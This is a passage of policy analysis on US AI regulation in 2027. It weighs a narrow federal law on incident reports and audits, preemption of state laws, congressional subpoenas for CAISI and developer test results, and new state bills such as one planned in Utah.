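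A narrow law on incident reports and audits therefore seems more likely than compulsory government testing or a power to suspend models. To pass, it would probably have to preempt some state laws, which the White House and industry have wanted all along. Owen Daniels of CSET suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March. That might help a bill pass, but the framework's aims, as listed by AP, concern children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill limited to those subjects would not help detect a jump in capability.

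The new majorities can also get information without the president's signature, because committees can issue subpoenas. They could ask CAISI for its unpublished test results, or a developer for its internal results on biology. This is probably the quickest way for Congress to learn more in 2027. But like the European Commission's requests for information, subpoenas will usually come only after something has gone wrong.

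State governments may move first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Every additional state law gives developers another reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. It also makes a badly timed preemption clause more harmful, because more state reporting would stop in the months before the federal system started.
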